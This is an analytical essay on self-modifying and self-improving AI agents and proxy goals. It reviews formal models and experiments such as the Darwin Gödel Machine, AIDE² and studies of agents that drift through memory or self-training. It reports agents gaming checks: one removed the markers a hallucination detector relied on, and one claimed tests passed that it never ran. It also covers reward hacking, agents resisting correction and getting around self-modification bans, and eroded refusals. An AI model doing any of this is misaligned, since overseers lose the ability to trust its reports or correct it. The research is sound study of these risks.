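### Changing a goal to influence others

Omohundro's last exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent may gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the result to a possible attacker. Revenge uses resources, so an agent without this desire would not retaliate, and the attacker would know that. The desire makes the threat credible, and the agent may never have to carry it out. This works only if the attacker can inspect the utility function or has other good evidence of what it contains.

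The same reasoning applies to promises and alliances, where it can lead an agent far from its original goal. Suppose an agent that values only wheat expects to grow 60 tonnes a year while it quarrels with a neighbour over water. The neighbour, who values only barley, offers to share the water if both of them rewrite themselves to value the two crops equally. The agent would then grow 80 tonnes of each, so it accepts, because 80 tonnes of wheat is better than 60. Later a third party offers enough water for 200 tonnes of barley and no wheat, on condition that the agent values only barley. The agent's new function gives each crop a weight of one half, so the offer is worth 100 and its present harvest is worth 80. It accepts again and ends up with no wheat, which its original function ranks below the 60 tonnes it expected at the start, even though it made both changes voluntarily.

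The agent could have prevented this by adding a rule, when it made the first change, that every later change must also be an improvement by its original function. But the neighbour might then have trusted it less, because the rule makes the agent's new concern for barley conditional. An agent that replaces its ideal goal with a proxy to save time faces the same danger, because it will judge its next change by the proxy unless it has arranged otherwise.

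### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that it holds for only one of three natural agent designs. At each step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function or program it will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ gives later steps less weight.

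Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and program, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after a modification. Write V(π, u) for the value of a future in which π chooses the actions and u judges the results. In this simplified notation, the three designs value an action as follows:

hedonistic: Q = E[u′ + γV(π, u′)]

ignorant: Q = E[u + γV(π, u)]

realistic: Q = E[u + γV(π′, u)]

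A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present program would keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the modified program will choose its later actions.

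Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Suppose each game counts as one step, γ is 0.9, and the program scores an average of 0.5 a game. Its future is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5. Suppose also that once winning no longer affects its utility, it will average only 0.1 a game, from the next game on.

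| Design | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of submitting the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Submits the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Leaves the function alone |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever. According to Everitt and colleagues, at worst it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving that score, and it may be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent has no wish to change itself but might do so by accident, because it can't tell a harmless modification from a disastrous one.

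For realistic agents, they prove that if the first program chooses optimally, then for every history h that actually occurs,

Q₁(h, π₍t₎(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Here Q₁ is the realistic value by the agent's original utility function, and π₍t₎ is the program the agent is running at time t. Each action the agent takes is as good by the original function as the one the original program would have taken, however often the agent has rewritten itself. The proof goes step by step. If a successor would act worse than the original program in some situation it might meet, choosing it has a lower value than keeping the original program, so an optimal agent does not choose it.

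Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agent can break ties in any way, so it may modify itself any number of times, but none of the changes is harmful as measured by its original utility function. For example, it might rewrite itself to speed up a calculation without changing its behaviour.

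They also point out some unwelcome consequences. If the designers made a mistake in the original function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

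The theorem's assumptions rule out Omohundro's exceptions. Utility in the model depends only on actions and observations in the world, so no utility function can refer to its own stored copy. The environment reacts only to what the agent does in the world, so no attacker or neighbour can respond to a change in its goal. The agent also evaluates every possible future without using any time or memory. This last assumption matters most for ideal and pragmatic goals, because an agent that needs no time or memory to evaluate its ideal goal has no use for a substitute.

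### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents also make bad choices. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) started with the realistic agent and gave it several kinds of limited error. They asked how much value it could lose by a given time in the worst case.

An agent that knows everything it needs but optimises imperfectly can lose value exponentially fast. Suppose it always picks an option whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps in which it may have modified itself, the value of its future can fall short of what was attainable by up to

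min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 23 steps, about 1 after 45, and 10 after 67, which is the most the agent could have obtained. The possible loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 1 that is 44 steps away counts for only about 0.01 today, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may accept a modification that causes it. An agent that couldn't modify itself would choose again at each step with the same small tolerance, so it could not commit itself to such a loss in advance.

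Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause losses that don't grow however long the agent runs, because it keeps acting on the same nearly correct knowledge and sees no gain in any change that would make things worse by that knowledge. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. If its predictions about the environment are slightly wrong instead, it can lose at most about 1.65.

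This result applies to a fixed pragmatic goal, which is a utility function with an error in it. An agent that swapped its ideal goal for a proxy and then optimised perfectly would lose only a small, constant amount of value, provided the proxy was close to the ideal goal everywhere. When the chess program badly misjudges a position, or the house search finds a mistyped listing, the error is far larger than ε, and these are the cases that matter. The agents that need proxies are also the ones that cannot optimise perfectly, and Tětek and colleagues find that combining an error in the utility function with imperfect optimisation can also cause an exponential loss of value.

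These worst cases show that the guarantee for perfect agents does not extend to nearly perfect ones. The paper does not claim that a typical agent would do so badly, and it leaves out any human who might correct the agent.

### Waiting for a proof

An agent could guard against its own mistakes by making a change only after proving that the change is worth making. Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a program in *Gödel Machines* and named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose work on self-referential statements inspired it.

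The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms. They describe how its hardware moves from one state to the next, what each computation costs, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. They also define its utility, typically the expected sum of all the rewards it will receive from now until the end of its life:

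u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of one particular theorem:

u(run the new code now) > u(leave the program as it is).

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this inequality is the value of leaving the program as it is and continuing to search, which includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. The machine may therefore reject an improvement and wait for a better one. Suppose it earns 10 units a day and has 100 days left. One rewrite would raise this to 20 a day, or 2,000 in total, but delete the proof searcher. If the unmodified machine would find a different rewrite after 10 days that earns 50 a day, waiting is worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 50 = 4,600. The inequality is false for the early rewrite,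 so the machine does not make that change. Schmidhuber therefore calls the machine's self-changes globally optimal, given its axioms and the limits of what anyone can prove.

A change to the utility function must pass the same test. Hibbard notes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one.

The drawback is the time it takes to find a proof. If a program tries all possible proofs in order of length, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If proofs are strings of bits, 10 more bits multiply the work by 1,024. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, so it finds a long but regular proof much sooner. Even so, the theorem it needs is hard to prove. A typical hardware axiom describes how a processor moves on to its next instruction, and the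 machine has to combine many such axioms to derive a conclusion about its rewards over the rest of its life.

Some good rewrites cannot be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore a rewrite if the statement that it helps is one of these. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much about such cases either. A real machine is more limited still, because it must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory. Builders of self-improving systems have mostly replaced proof with testing.

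Even a correct proof does not guarantee that a rewrite will preserve the agent's ideal goal. The theorem compares expected utilities, so a rewrite that might destroy the goal can still pass if it will probably go well and the gain is large enough.

### When replacing the goal serves the goal

Dmytry's post about deadlines describes this gamble for an AI whose builders have proved that its goals are good for people. The AI might replace those goals with others that it can evaluate faster and that will probably lead to the same results. It gives up some reliability to become more capable, because the exchange raises expected utility by its original goals. Dmytry adds that the AI's confidence in the new goals need not even exceed one half.

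Suppose an agent will achieve 60 units of utility if it keeps its ideal goal. It could instead build a faster successor that runs on a proxy. The successor would have a 90% chance of achieving 80 units, as measured by the ideal goal, and a 10% chance of achieving nothing because the proxy fails. The expected result is 0.9 × 80 = 72, which is more than 60, so the agent should build the successor. The same holds whenever the chance of success is above 60/80, or 75%. If success were worth 200 units, a 40% chance would be enough, since 0.4 × 200 = 80.

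A self-improving agent would face this choice repeatedly. Suppose the terms stay the same, so each replacement has an independent 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise multiplies the yield by 4/3. The agent collects its yield after the last replacement. In the table, "survives" means that the agent still serves its original goal.

| Replacements | Yield if the goal survives | Chance that it survives | Expected yield |
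|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| 5 | 253 | 59% | 149 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 35% | 372 |
| 20 | 18,920 | 12% | 2,300 |

Each replacement multiplies the expected yield by 1.2, so ten of them multiply it by about 6.2, but the most likely yield after ten replacements is zero. Stopping never looks better to the agent, because the terms are the same at every step. If it could continue forever, it would almost certainly lose its goal, even though each decision would have been correct by the standard of expected utility.

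A limit on utility changes this only if it is fairly low. If no outcome can be worth more than 100, the agent makes two replacements and stops, because a third would risk 100 units for no possible gain. The agent then has an 81% chance of keeping its goal. With a limit of 1,000, it still makes all ten replacements.

The example treats the yield itself as utility. If the yield is an amount of something, such as tonnes of food, each extra tonne may matter less than the one before. An agent whose utility is the square root of the yield would still accept the gamble, since 0.9 × √80 (about 8.05) is greater than √60 (about 7.75). An agent whose utility is the cube root would refuse it.

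Correlated risks can make the gamble safer. If all ten successors rely on the same proxy, and the only risk is that the proxy is unsound, they succeed or fail together. The goal then has a 90% chance of surviving all ten replacements, and the expected yield is about 959. An agent whose goal survived the first replacement would also have learned that the proxy works.

But a proxy that works for one successor may fail for a more powerful one that searches harder. Suppose the chance of success starts at 90% and falls by 3 percentage points with each replacement. The agent gains from each of the first five replacements and is indifferent to the sixth, when the chance is 75%. Stopping after five raises its expected yield from 60 to the maximum of about 105, but leaves only a 42% chance that its goal has survived.

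The agent also has to estimate these chances. If it considers many possible successors and picks the one with the best estimate, it will tend to pick one it has overestimated, just as the chess program does when it compares 1,000 positions. Near the 75% threshold, a small overestimate makes a bad gamble look good.

All of this is consistent with Omohundro's premise, because the agent judges each change by its present utility function. In Everitt's model it would refuse the gamble, because thinking uses no time or other resources there and the agent can have the successor's abilities without giving up its goal. When evaluating the goal takes time that the agent needs for something else, replacing the goal with a proxy can serve the original goal better than keeping it, and an expected-utility maximiser would then make the replacement.

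### A ban on modifying itself under a pragmatic goal

The commenter who supplied the term "pragmatic goals" saw little problem in Dmytry's gamble, as long as the agent was forbidden to use such goals for self-modification. The agent could use a crude score to plan a delivery route, but it would have to consult its ideal goal before changing its own program.

Another participant objected that this only moves the problem up a level. The agent could first change the rule to allow itself to use pragmatic goals when it modifies itself, and could do the same to any further rule that protects the first. The commenter replied that a machine can distinguish temporarily swapping in an approved pragmatic goal from making more serious changes to itself.

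That answer is right that the machine can tell the two apart, which removes part of the objection. Changing the rule is itself a self-modification, so the agent would have to judge that change by its ideal goal too. But if using pragmatic goals for self-modification raises expected utility as measured by the ideal goal, the agent will find this out and drop the rule. Dmytry made the same point when he suggested that the AI might find the constraint silly and inconsistent with its purpose, and look for ways to get rid of it.

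The designers could try to make the ban part of the goal by giving the agent a strong dislike of such changes. Omohundro considered a similar idea, giving an agent a kind of revulsion at altering its own source code, and expected it to fail. The agent might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and make its changes there. The commenter wanted machines to have a good sense of identity, so that they would count such helpers as part of themselves, but did not explain how a designer would define identity.

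The ban also requires the agent to use its ideal goal where that is hardest, in judging changes to its own program. Such a change affects everything the agent will ever do, so judging it by the ideal goal takes far more computation than judging a single action. An agent that uses a proxy to choose its next chess move cannot work out exactly how a new program would affect every game it will play. If taken literally, the ban would stop nearly all self-modification.

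A milder ban would allow changes that the agent can check without evaluating the goal. If it replaces bubble sort with quicksort, it only needs to know that both return the same list. If it speeds up its planning, it may be able to confirm that the code defining its goal is unchanged. Everitt and colleagues had improvements of this kind in mind when they argued against punishing all self-modification. The milder ban still excludes methods that are faster because they are less accurate, and for some problems those are the only faster methods.

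The strongest complaint in the thread about this exclusion was that the ban handicaps the agents that obey it. Dmytry had seen naive programs produce less accurate results in 10 days than advanced ones did in 10 seconds. An AI that stuck to exact methods might gain very little from a bigger computer. The participant who raised the problem of levels added that a well-meaning AI under the ban could lose to a rival that wasn't, and that this loss might be worse than anything the AI risked by being pragmatic.

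The possibility of a rival can justify a gamble that the agent should otherwise refuse. Suppose the successor worth 80 units has only a 70% chance of success. Its expected yield is 56, so an agent that can achieve 60 by keeping its goal should refuse the gamble. Now suppose that a rival may appear, and that the unmodified agent would lose everything to it but the successor would lose nothing. If the chance of a rival is above 1 in 15, or about 7%, the expected yield from keeping the goal falls below 56, and the agent should take the gamble.

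The commenter replied that machines under the ban would still do useful work and so contribute to progress in general. This does not answer the complaint about rivals, but that complaint assumes that the agent is right about the danger and that nobody can restrain the rival. If the agent misjudges either, it could convince itself to replace its goal when it did not need to, and its rival could be reasoning the same way about it.

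### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn how to serve it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that accept any change to themselves that provably and immediately raises their utility, as measured on the limited data they have. This score is, in effect, a pragmatic goal. The paper describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise the score while weakening the conditions that let the agent learn from data.

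Suppose an agent uses the temperature of a kitchen to predict whether dough will rise. It begins with rules that switch between yes and no at a single temperature. It then uses polynomials of higher and higher degree to allow two switches, then three, and so on. Each extension fits the past batches at least as well as the one before. With 20 past batches at different temperatures, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of results, even one produced by tossing coins, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent can predict whether tomorrow's dough will rise.

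Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. A family is learnable, in the sense that matters here, if a single amount of data is enough to get close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever process generates the data.

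Wang and colleagues apply this to all the rules that an agent could ever reach by following its own policy for changing itself. Call this collection G. Their main theorem is that G is learnable if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K.

If the agent's policy lets it keep adding flexibility without limit, no amount of data is enough for every case, and changing the learning method cannot fix this. Changes to the agent's architecture, such as adding a planner or a memory, matter because they make new rules available to it. Changes that each look harmless can together break the limit on flexibility.

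The paper proposes a two-part test called Two-Gate. The agent sets aside validation data and fixes in advance a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most K. It accepts a change only if the new rules stay within that family and validation error falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which validation error is likely to differ from true error for any rule in the family. Since the old and new validation errors could each be off by ε, a fall of this size means that, with high probability, true error has fallen by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most 10 changes.

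The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and an agent that loses such a guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well even when worst-case theory doesn't guarantee it. Their theory also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent acting in the world. Once the agent fits all its data, it can't improve the fit by adding flexibility, so to prove that it would keep adding flexibility forever, they assume a utility function that rewards flexibility itself. An agent that planned further ahead, as Omohundro's does, would have a reason to protect its ability to learn.

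The result is relevant to whether people could correct an agent that had adopted a bad proxy. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that human feedback, written principles and similar safety measures all give the agent a finite set of signals to learn from. An agent that has made itself too flexible may fit every correction and still not apply the lesson to new cases.

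Two-Gate has the same problem as the ban on pragmatic self-modification. An agent that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite the test, and it has a reason to do so whenever a weaker test would let it raise its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this. They suggest making the test impossible to change, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring that any change to the test preserve the same limit on flexibility. Omohundro's warning about barriers applies to the first two, since a capable agent would treat them as obstacles to work around unless its own goal gave it a reason to want them.

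## What have self-improving systems built so far shown?

The self-improving systems built so far evaluate each new version by its score on a set of tasks. The score is a pragmatic goal. The builders want an agent that does useful work, and often one that is good at improving itself, but they can't measure either directly.

A score can mislead because the tasks don't represent what the builders want, even if the system really did them. It can also mislead because the system exploited the test and raised its score without doing the tasks. Neither problem shows that the system's goal has changed, meaning that it now acts on a new objective. Builders can fix unrepresentative tasks by choosing better ones, but a system whose goal has changed might do well on those too.

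### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs of the original Gödel machine with programming tests. The system started as a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. Only the program could change, including its tools and its way of working through a task.

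In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent studies the logs from its own tests, proposes one new feature and adds it to its code to produce a child. The system then gives the child 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of tasks in changing existing Python software, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents gets another 140.

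A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Its score affects only how often the system builds on it. Keeping low-scoring agents helped. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their own parents. The system did worse when it kept only the latest working agent, and also when the original agent wrote all the changes.

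After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used for selection. On the full set it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two-thirds as large. The original agent's scores on the two sets were nearly the same, but the winning agent scored about 7 points higher on the 50 tasks than on the full set. Such overestimates usually occur when a system picks the highest of many estimates.

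The improvements also helped when the model or the benchmark changed. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. The best agent from Polyglot did only slightly better than the original on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20.0%.

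The designers chose the proxy here, and the agents could not edit the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. Nothing in these runs suggests that the goal changed. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since rewriting its own code is a programming task.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the language model, Claude. When the record of a task grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

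Each agent got a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. It earned up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use. It could earn more only if it met this condition, by using tools in every call to the model. The program wrote special markers into the log whenever the model really used a tool. To detect invented tool use, the check looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they would appear only if the model was imitating a tool call.

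In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent reached the perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the check looked for, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The model could still invent results, and the check could no longer detect them.

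This agent exploited a proxy that the designers had chosen for the test. It is less clear whether it did so on purpose. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and a comment in the altered program describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so the agent may have disabled the check by accident while tidying up the log. But agents exploited the check more often when they could see it, which suggests that not every case was an accident. The selection process favours the agent with 2.0 over the agent with 1.67 whatever the motive.

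### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. For each agent in a finished run, they compared the score used for selection with the best score among its descendants. The correlation would be near 1 if an agent's own score reliably predicted how well its descendants would do. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. They found similarly weak correlations for SICA, which, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), chooses the agent with the best benchmark score to make the next edit to the code.

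Their alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

CMP(a) = passes in the clade of a / (passes + failures in the clade of a).

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 and 7, while agent B passes only 9 but its children pass 13 and 14. A scores higher than B on its own, with 60% against 45%, but B's clade passes 36 of 60 tests against 27 for A's, so the system should usually build on B. To choose, the system draws a plausible value at random for each agent and extends the one with the highest draw. The draws vary more for agents with few results, so a new line can be chosen even if its ratio isn't the highest.

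The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop using computation on an agent that keeps failing. Wang and colleagues compared it with the other two systems, starting all three from the same agent and allowing each system up to 800 test results.

| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
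| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Final score on SWE-bench (start: 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score on Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours on Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The difference between 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks is two tasks, which could easily be luck. SICA also ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench and stopped improving less than halfway through. The saving in processor time is more convincing. The correlations in the table give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade measure's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, though on Polyglot it rises to 0.87.

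A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks started with a stronger agent and raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks that the system had never used, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about the same as that of a leading human-designed agent that used the same language model (39.6%).

Wang and colleagues found that the designers of earlier systems had picked a score that poorly predicts which lines of agents will do well. No agent cheated, and no agent's goal changed. The original Gödel machine avoids the designers' mistake because its theorem includes the value of later rewrites. Wang and colleagues prove that a system which knew the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, the system can repeat its tests, proofs use no resources and every rewrite uses the same amount. Their estimate of CMP predicts later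 scores better than the earlier measure did, but it still counts passes on a benchmark, and those scores may be no better than before as a guide to useful programming.

### Letting agents rewrite how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns an agent's test logs into instructions for its next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents rewrite that procedure too. It also extends the agents' tasks beyond programming to predicting which papers a conference would accept and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot.

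In the robot task, the system chooses a pragmatic goal for another learner by writing the reward function used to train a robot. The designers judged each function by how high the trained robot raised its torso. A standard reward function that optimised this measure directly scored 0.348. The functions that the evolved agents wrote had a median score of 0.372, and they almost always led the robot to jump rather than just stand tall. The improvement is modest but consistent with the experiments with birds and worms, in which the designers also judged the substitute goal by their original measure.

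On the conference papers, the agents' accuracy rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a human-designed reviewing agent. Part of this gain is trivial, because the original agent scored 0 only for giving its answers in the wrong format. The proxy is also narrow by design, since it measures agreement with the conference's decisions and not the quality of the review.

During one run, the system set itself a target that nobody had given it. In notes it had started keeping on its own versions, it described one that judged 63% of the papers correctly as too harsh, because that version accepted only a quarter of them, and it praised the balance of another that judged 61% correctly. In a later note, it aimed for a rejection rate of 55% to 65%. This was a pragmatic goal, since the official score counted only accuracy. It was harmless because accuracy still determined which versions the system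 built on.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze them, and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the best resulting agents had a median score of 0.630, compared with 0 for the original procedure. When the evolved procedure started from the original task-solving agent, the gain was almost the same, at 0.620, so the procedure accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The starting agents again failed partly because of the answer format, so the difference in scores overstates the difference in skill.

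The agents in the main experiments could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parent agents. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming its training score.

An experiment in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closer to letting agents change their goals. Coding agents were given written values, such as openness or conservation, and competed on programming-contest problems. In some runs, they could revise these values in every round and carry the revisions forward. Agents that started with openness ended with lower scores when they could revise their values than when their values were fixed, while agents that started with conservation ended with higher scores. Scores for the other values did not change detectably. The range of average final scores across values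 was also only a third as wide when agents could revise them.

The experimenters chose the starting values, and the agents controlled the revisions. The experiment is therefore the most direct test so far of a system that is allowed to edit something like its own goal. But similar scores don't show that the agents had developed similar goals. A statement of values in a language model's instructions is also only one influence on its behaviour, so a revised statement is weak evidence that the model's goal has changed.

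### An AI research agent that improves another

Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, has published its own evidence on AI systems doing AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system called AIDE², and all of the results are self-reported. An inner agent receives some code and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model, and works until it has spent a fixed budget. While it works it sees a public score. The system grades it on private data that it never sees:

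g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_private(x_t),

where x_t is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and T is the number of tasks. An outer agent then proposes a rewrite of the inner agent, and the system keeps the rewrite only if g rises above the best grade so far.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The system used this grade to choose the final agent, so results on other tasks are better evidence of improvement. On four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

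The company also measured reward hacking, which here means a gain on the visible score without a matching gain on the real objective. It tested the agents on writing fast low-level code for AI computations, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. The first agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases. The improved agent still did so in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Although nobody had selected directly for less hacking, a plausible cause of the drop is that the private grade gives no credit for tricks that work only on the public score, so agents inclined to use them were less likely to be selected.

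By contrast, in a study of code-optimising agents described in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8% between 10 and 100 steps of optimisation. The two findings are compatible because the studies worked differently. In the *SpecBench* study, an agent kept optimising the same visible score, which gave it more chances to find the score's errors. AIDE² compared different agents and used a hidden grade to choose among them. In both cases, the agents exploited a proxy that the designers had chosen.

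The engineers' agent proposed all of the rewrites in the main AIDE² run, so it is generous to call that run "recursive". To test whether the system had produced a better improver, the company put one of its discovered agents in the outer role. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for claims of recursive self-improvement, reports that the averages over three runs with each outer agent were 0.780 and 0.782, and that the company called the comparison inconclusive. The review also notes that in STOP, an earlier system, the self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on two weaker models. The evidence that systems can build better agents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can build better improvers, with the mathematics-grading result from *Hyperagents* as the main exception.

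### Agents that change through experience

An agent can also change without rounds of selection, by storing memories, collecting tools or training on data it generates. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how these changes affect an agent's safety.

A clear case of a system choosing its own proxy is a simulated customer-service agent with a memory of past conversations and the ratings that customers gave. The designers had supplied the ratings as a proxy for good service. The agent was tested after every ten of 100 simulated conversations, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, which made refunds its own proxy for ratings.

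Shao and colleagues tested seven leading language models for the same weakness. They wrote 40 histories in sales, service, medicine and finance. In each, an action coincided with success, and the model then faced a new case where that action would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model ever chose it. Because the researchers deliberately put a misleading pattern in the histories, these figures show how easily a model adopts such a pattern, not how often one would arise in normal use.

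When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. One added instruction would be unlikely to help so much if the memories had permanently changed the models' goals, so a better explanation is that the models relied too heavily on a poor measure.

Memory can preserve an exploit as well as a mistaken rule. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered earlier games. The test deliberately included a way to cheat by finding the hidden solution. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Some of this pattern is unsurprising, since a model that had not cheated may never have noticed the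 trick.

Other changes in the study by Shao and colleagues made the models less safe without any visible exploit. One coding agent spent three rounds distilling strategies from its past programming work. With those strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Another system spent 20 rounds optimising its workflow for a programming benchmark, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow looked harmless, since it only produced three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The designers had chosen poor measures, which tracked programming success but left out safety, just as the recommender's proxy left out well-being.

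Self-training is the most plausible case of a changed goal, because it alters the language model itself. Shao and colleagues tested models that invent programming problems and learn from trying to solve them. Every model became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, the decline was gradual. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. The designers chose the reward, and the systems generated the training data. Even here, the models may have either lost a habit of refusing or gained a new objective, and the results fit both explanations equally well. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to show that a trained model seeks something it did not seek before.

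To test the fourth route, tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. For example, it might write a tool for unpacking an archive file and later use it on a file built to overwrite system data. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The agents chose to rely on a tool's earlier success as a measure of its safety, and it was a poor one. When the agents took in outside software with hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7.28% of it. This failure to recognise danger is not evidence about the agents' goals.

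### Three time horizons for one model

All of these systems need a score that remains informative as the agent gets stronger. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it could not produce such a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts the cheating.

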